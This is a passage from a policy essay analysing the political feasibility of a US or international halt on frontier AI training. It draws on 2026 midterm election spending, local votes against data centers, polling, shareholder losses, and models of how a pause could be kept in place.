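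Share ownership spreads the losses well beyond the industry. Roughly six in ten Americans own shares, mostly through retirement accounts, but most of them own little. In the milder version of McCluskey's scenario, American households lose $11 trillion. If the losses were spread as in the fossil-fuel study described earlier, households in the poorer half would lose just under $6,000 each on average, and those in the richest tenth about $550,000. Opposition would therefore be broad but strongest among the wealthy, who are few but give a lot of money to politicians.

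### What the industry's money bought in 2026

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of that money. Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light federal regulation, began with $140 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Olson's argument gives no reason to expect the side asking for regulation to spend more.

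Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Of the 48 candidates it backed, 41 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) looked at competitive races instead. By the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI funds had lost nine of the twelve called races. Those funds had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. This count is a better test of money in politics generally than of AI money, because the crypto industry's main fund spent $166 million in the midterms.

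Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it put $8 million into defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so spending alone doesn't explain his defeat. But the victory also mobilised AI safety advocates, and so many OpenAI employees objected that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

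Other spending achieved even less. In South Carolina, the network spent more than $4.1 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In Florida, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor but endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

These defeats don't show that the industry would be weak against a ban. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stayed out of the general elections. None of these races was decided by the question of whether to ban frontier training. Leading the Future spent $54 million, which NVIDIA's data-center business takes in in a little more than an hour. If a bill threatened chip owners with losses of $370 billion, they would have reason to spend far more.

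The industry also has the easier task, because it only needs to block a ban. In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That means 41 of the 100 senators can stop an ordinary bill. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 can stop one. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a law imposing a halt therefore needs either his consent or much of his party voting to override him.

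### Voters against data centers

The elections gave better evidence that voters will not always defend an industry that brings investment. According to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against the industry on all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some were bans or temporary moratoriums, while others limited energy use or only advised officials to act. Counts differ, and NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

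Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. All three states are centers of the data center build-out, and the winners took a hard line on it, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Texas matters most because it has about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that analysts expect these results to slow construction.

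The change in Texas began before the vote. In 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as the backlash grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found some permits still going out, and that the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only", promised a real moratorium and won. Abbott's pause may have been weak, but with tens of billions of dollars at stake for his state, he had decided that defending data center construction was riskier than restricting it.

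It is harder to say how many votes the issue changed. Newsweek rated members of Congress on their support for AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But Republicans as a group lean that way, and the article gives no comparable figure for those who kept their seats, so we can't tell from it whether boosters were more likely to lose.

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. High prices and corruption hurt Republicans everywhere, and Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, more than the two AI networks spent combined.

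### Do people who oppose data centers want a halt?

Olson's argument works in reverse for data centers. The neighbours bear the noise and may pay more for electricity, while the benefits go to AI users and shareholders across the country, so the neighbours are the concentrated, organised group. A training halt would give them little, because finished data centers would keep using power. Many would be satisfied if the company moved its project to another state, and analysts quoted by Free Press Journal think such moves could happen.

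Still, some of the hostility is directed at AI itself. CBS News found that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good and that these voters oppose a data center in their community, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. Data centers are easier to vote against than software, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that they also represent people's fear of being replaced by AI.

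Polls about the pace of development are more relevant. The table lists two, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), along with the NBC exit poll and a Gallup survey that Newsweek cites.

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May 2026 | Seven in ten would oppose an AI data center in their community |
| CBS News | Mid-September 2026 | Most want AI development slowed; very few want it stopped completely |
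| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| NBC News exit poll | November 2026 | 76% would oppose a local data center; two-thirds think AI will do more harm than good |

The CBS result seems unfavorable to a ban, but the question's wording makes it hard to interpret. Someone who hears that AI development would stop "completely" may imagine that chatbots would disappear, which a training halt would not cause. A person who wants AI slowed could reasonably support or oppose such a halt. The polls are better evidence of support for a slowdown than for a halt of any kind.

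None of these results measures what people would be willing to pay for a halt. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may feel differently after a halt has cut their retirement savings by a fifth. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll also said it was highly important for the government to help the economy grow.

Trump's other argument did less well in the same poll. Slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, while about eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast.

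### The industry is divided over a slowdown, but hardly over a ban

Olson's argument works best when the losers are united, but they are divided over a slowdown. Amodei, Altman and Musk all supported pacing AI development in September, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to help develop tools to do so. Investors also seem to have expected a slowdown to hurt chipmakers but help some companies that buy chips.

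A training halt would probably unite the two networks in opposition. Amodei funds Public First, yet he considers stopping AI development undesirable. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, though they differ over regulation. The companies that now pay for advertisements supporting stricter rules might well pay for ones opposing a ban, and legislators would then be unable to quote one developer against another.

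Supporters of a halt could try to keep the industry divided by starting with the measure that parts of it accept. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the waiting period for new models. A law granting that power would face less opposition than a ban, even though the agency could later use it to delay a dangerous model for much longer. The companies would notice this too and press for a limit on extensions.

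### Does waiting make a halt harder?

Some supporters of a halt argue that the political difficulty of imposing one is growing exponentially, so that within a few years no government could stop AI, however obvious the danger. Spending, at least, has grown exponentially. Capital spending by the four largest buyers rose by about 65% in 2025 and is on course to rise by more than 90% in 2026.

But the value of what a halt would destroy cannot keep growing unless spending does, because chips don't last long. If companies spend the same amount every year on equipment that loses its value evenly over its life, the total value eventually settles at:

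value = yearly spending × life in years / 2

The total is divided by two because the machines are, on average, halfway through their lives. If the four companies spent $650 billion a year on chips and servers that last six years, the equipment would be worth $1.95 trillion after six years, and waiting longer would not increase its value. If they then halved that spending permanently, the value would fall to $975 billion over the next six years. Buildings and power connections last longer and would keep accumulating, but a halt would destroy less of their value.

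A market collapse would lower the cost of a ban faster by reducing the value of AI shares and equipment. It would also leave the industry with less money to spend on politics. But a government might be especially reluctant to add to the losses during a collapse, and waiting for one is risky because AI could become dangerous first.

In 2026, the industry's investment nearly doubled, while Abbott went from courting data centers to restricting them and voters elected candidates who promised to go further. One election year is too little to establish a trend, but these events are hard to reconcile with the idea that every dollar invested automatically makes a ban politically harder.

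Barnett gives a more careful version of the worry. He lists the ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. One is society's dependence on AI, which he rates as difficult to reverse. As companies, armed forces and households come to rely on AI, the immediate costs of restraint become more visible, even if the risks of continuing are larger. People may also grow attached to AI companions or expect medical breakthroughs from the next model. But he thinks lost jobs and criminal misuse could offset the resulting support for AI.

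Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, though he expects them to become richer and lobby harder, perhaps using their own models to persuade the public. One AI company has apparently already funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. He rates only technical developments as almost impossible to reverse, such as better algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

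His two kinds of obstacle are connected. Once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, a training halt may no longer be enough, and dependence on AI services adds most to the cost of the alternative, a compute shutdown. A government that waits too long may therefore need a shutdown after it has become much more expensive.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the opposite concern, that a pause could come too early. People might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be useful. Supporters of a halt reply that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but is unlikely to be true in 2026. Their reply is reasonable given how much more capable the models are, but if a halt averts a danger that voters never noticed, many of them will still think it came too early.

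### Passing a halt and keeping it

A government can sometimes impose a very expensive measure if it acts at the right moment, as Germany did when it decided to phase out nuclear power within months of the Fukushima accident. A serious AI accident could create a similar moment in the United States and quickly weaken most of the obstacles described above. In McCluskey's scenario, governments act after job losses and alarming accidents.

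Keeping a halt in place is a separate problem from enacting it, because the costs become visible only after the vote, when the fear that led to it may be fading. McCluskey wrote on Bayesian Investor that a moderately effective pause would create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause". He expected voters' fear of losing their jobs to counter those pressures, but he could not predict what national security officials would want and did not claim to know which side would win.

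"Medium-sized" seems low for a measure that cuts the S&P 500 by 28% in his own model. In April 2025, the index fell about 12% in four trading days after Trump announced broad tariffs, and he suspended many of them for 90 days. But a president acting alone can suspend tariffs, while repealing a halt could require an act of Congress or withdrawal from a treaty. Those steps take longer, and share prices might partly recover in the meantime.

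The pressure from shareholders would continue after prices recovered. AI shares would rise sharply on any sign that the halt was ending, so their owners would have a reason to lobby for as long as it lasted. They might not need repeal, and could instead ask for a higher computing threshold, an exemption for medicine or the armed forces, or fewer inspectors. Germany's first nuclear phase-out lasted eight years before a government friendlier to the utilities extended the plants' lives.

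A training halt might disappoint workers who supported it to protect their jobs, because companies could still replace them with existing models. A clerk who lost her job this way a year after the halt would have little reason to defend it. People whose work only a better model could do would have more reason, but most of them would never learn that the halt had protected them.

Bostrom also suggests that a pause could lead to a recession and general pessimism, in which people see the world as a fight over limited resources and become more tribal and more inclined to conflict. That would make it harder for governments to trust each other's inspectors, as they would need to. Critics reply that the world economy is far from dependent on human-level AI and prospered before AI existed.

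The reply is correct about the long run but leaves out the transition. Ending a boom can cause a recession even if the economy did well before the boom began. How much a recession would poison politics probably depends on its severity. The economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 democracies since 1870 and found that far-right parties gained many votes after financial crises but not after ordinary recessions. By the estimates in earlier sections, a training halt would probably cause a sharp slowdown without a banking crisis, so Bostrom's concern applies mainly to a compute shutdown.

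Bostrom also fears that a brief moratorium could become permanent. Either this or the gradual weakening described above could happen, depending on who gains influence once the halt is in place. An industry that a law has mostly destroyed has few employees left to lobby for it, but a training halt would leave the AI industry large and profitable enough to keep lobbying against the halt.

An international halt also has to last even if its members suspect each other of cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that pause together, though either could still cheat. One starts six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped, so the leader would have up to a year to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling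 their computing power every six months, so if the lagging country resumed after two years, it would need only 5.74 months to reach that level.

With less warning, each country must monitor the other more closely to deter cheating, which costs more. In Gan's example, the warning time falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate for 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not work even at the start. The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates, because the numbers are illustrative. The initial warning time of 12 months comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

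The warning time shrinks because the stock of chips grows. A cap on chip production would slow or stop that growth, but it would also cost NVIDIA, Taiwan and South Korea more than any other measure. Exempting chip factories would make a halt easier to pass, but by Gan's reasoning it would also make the halt harder to maintain.
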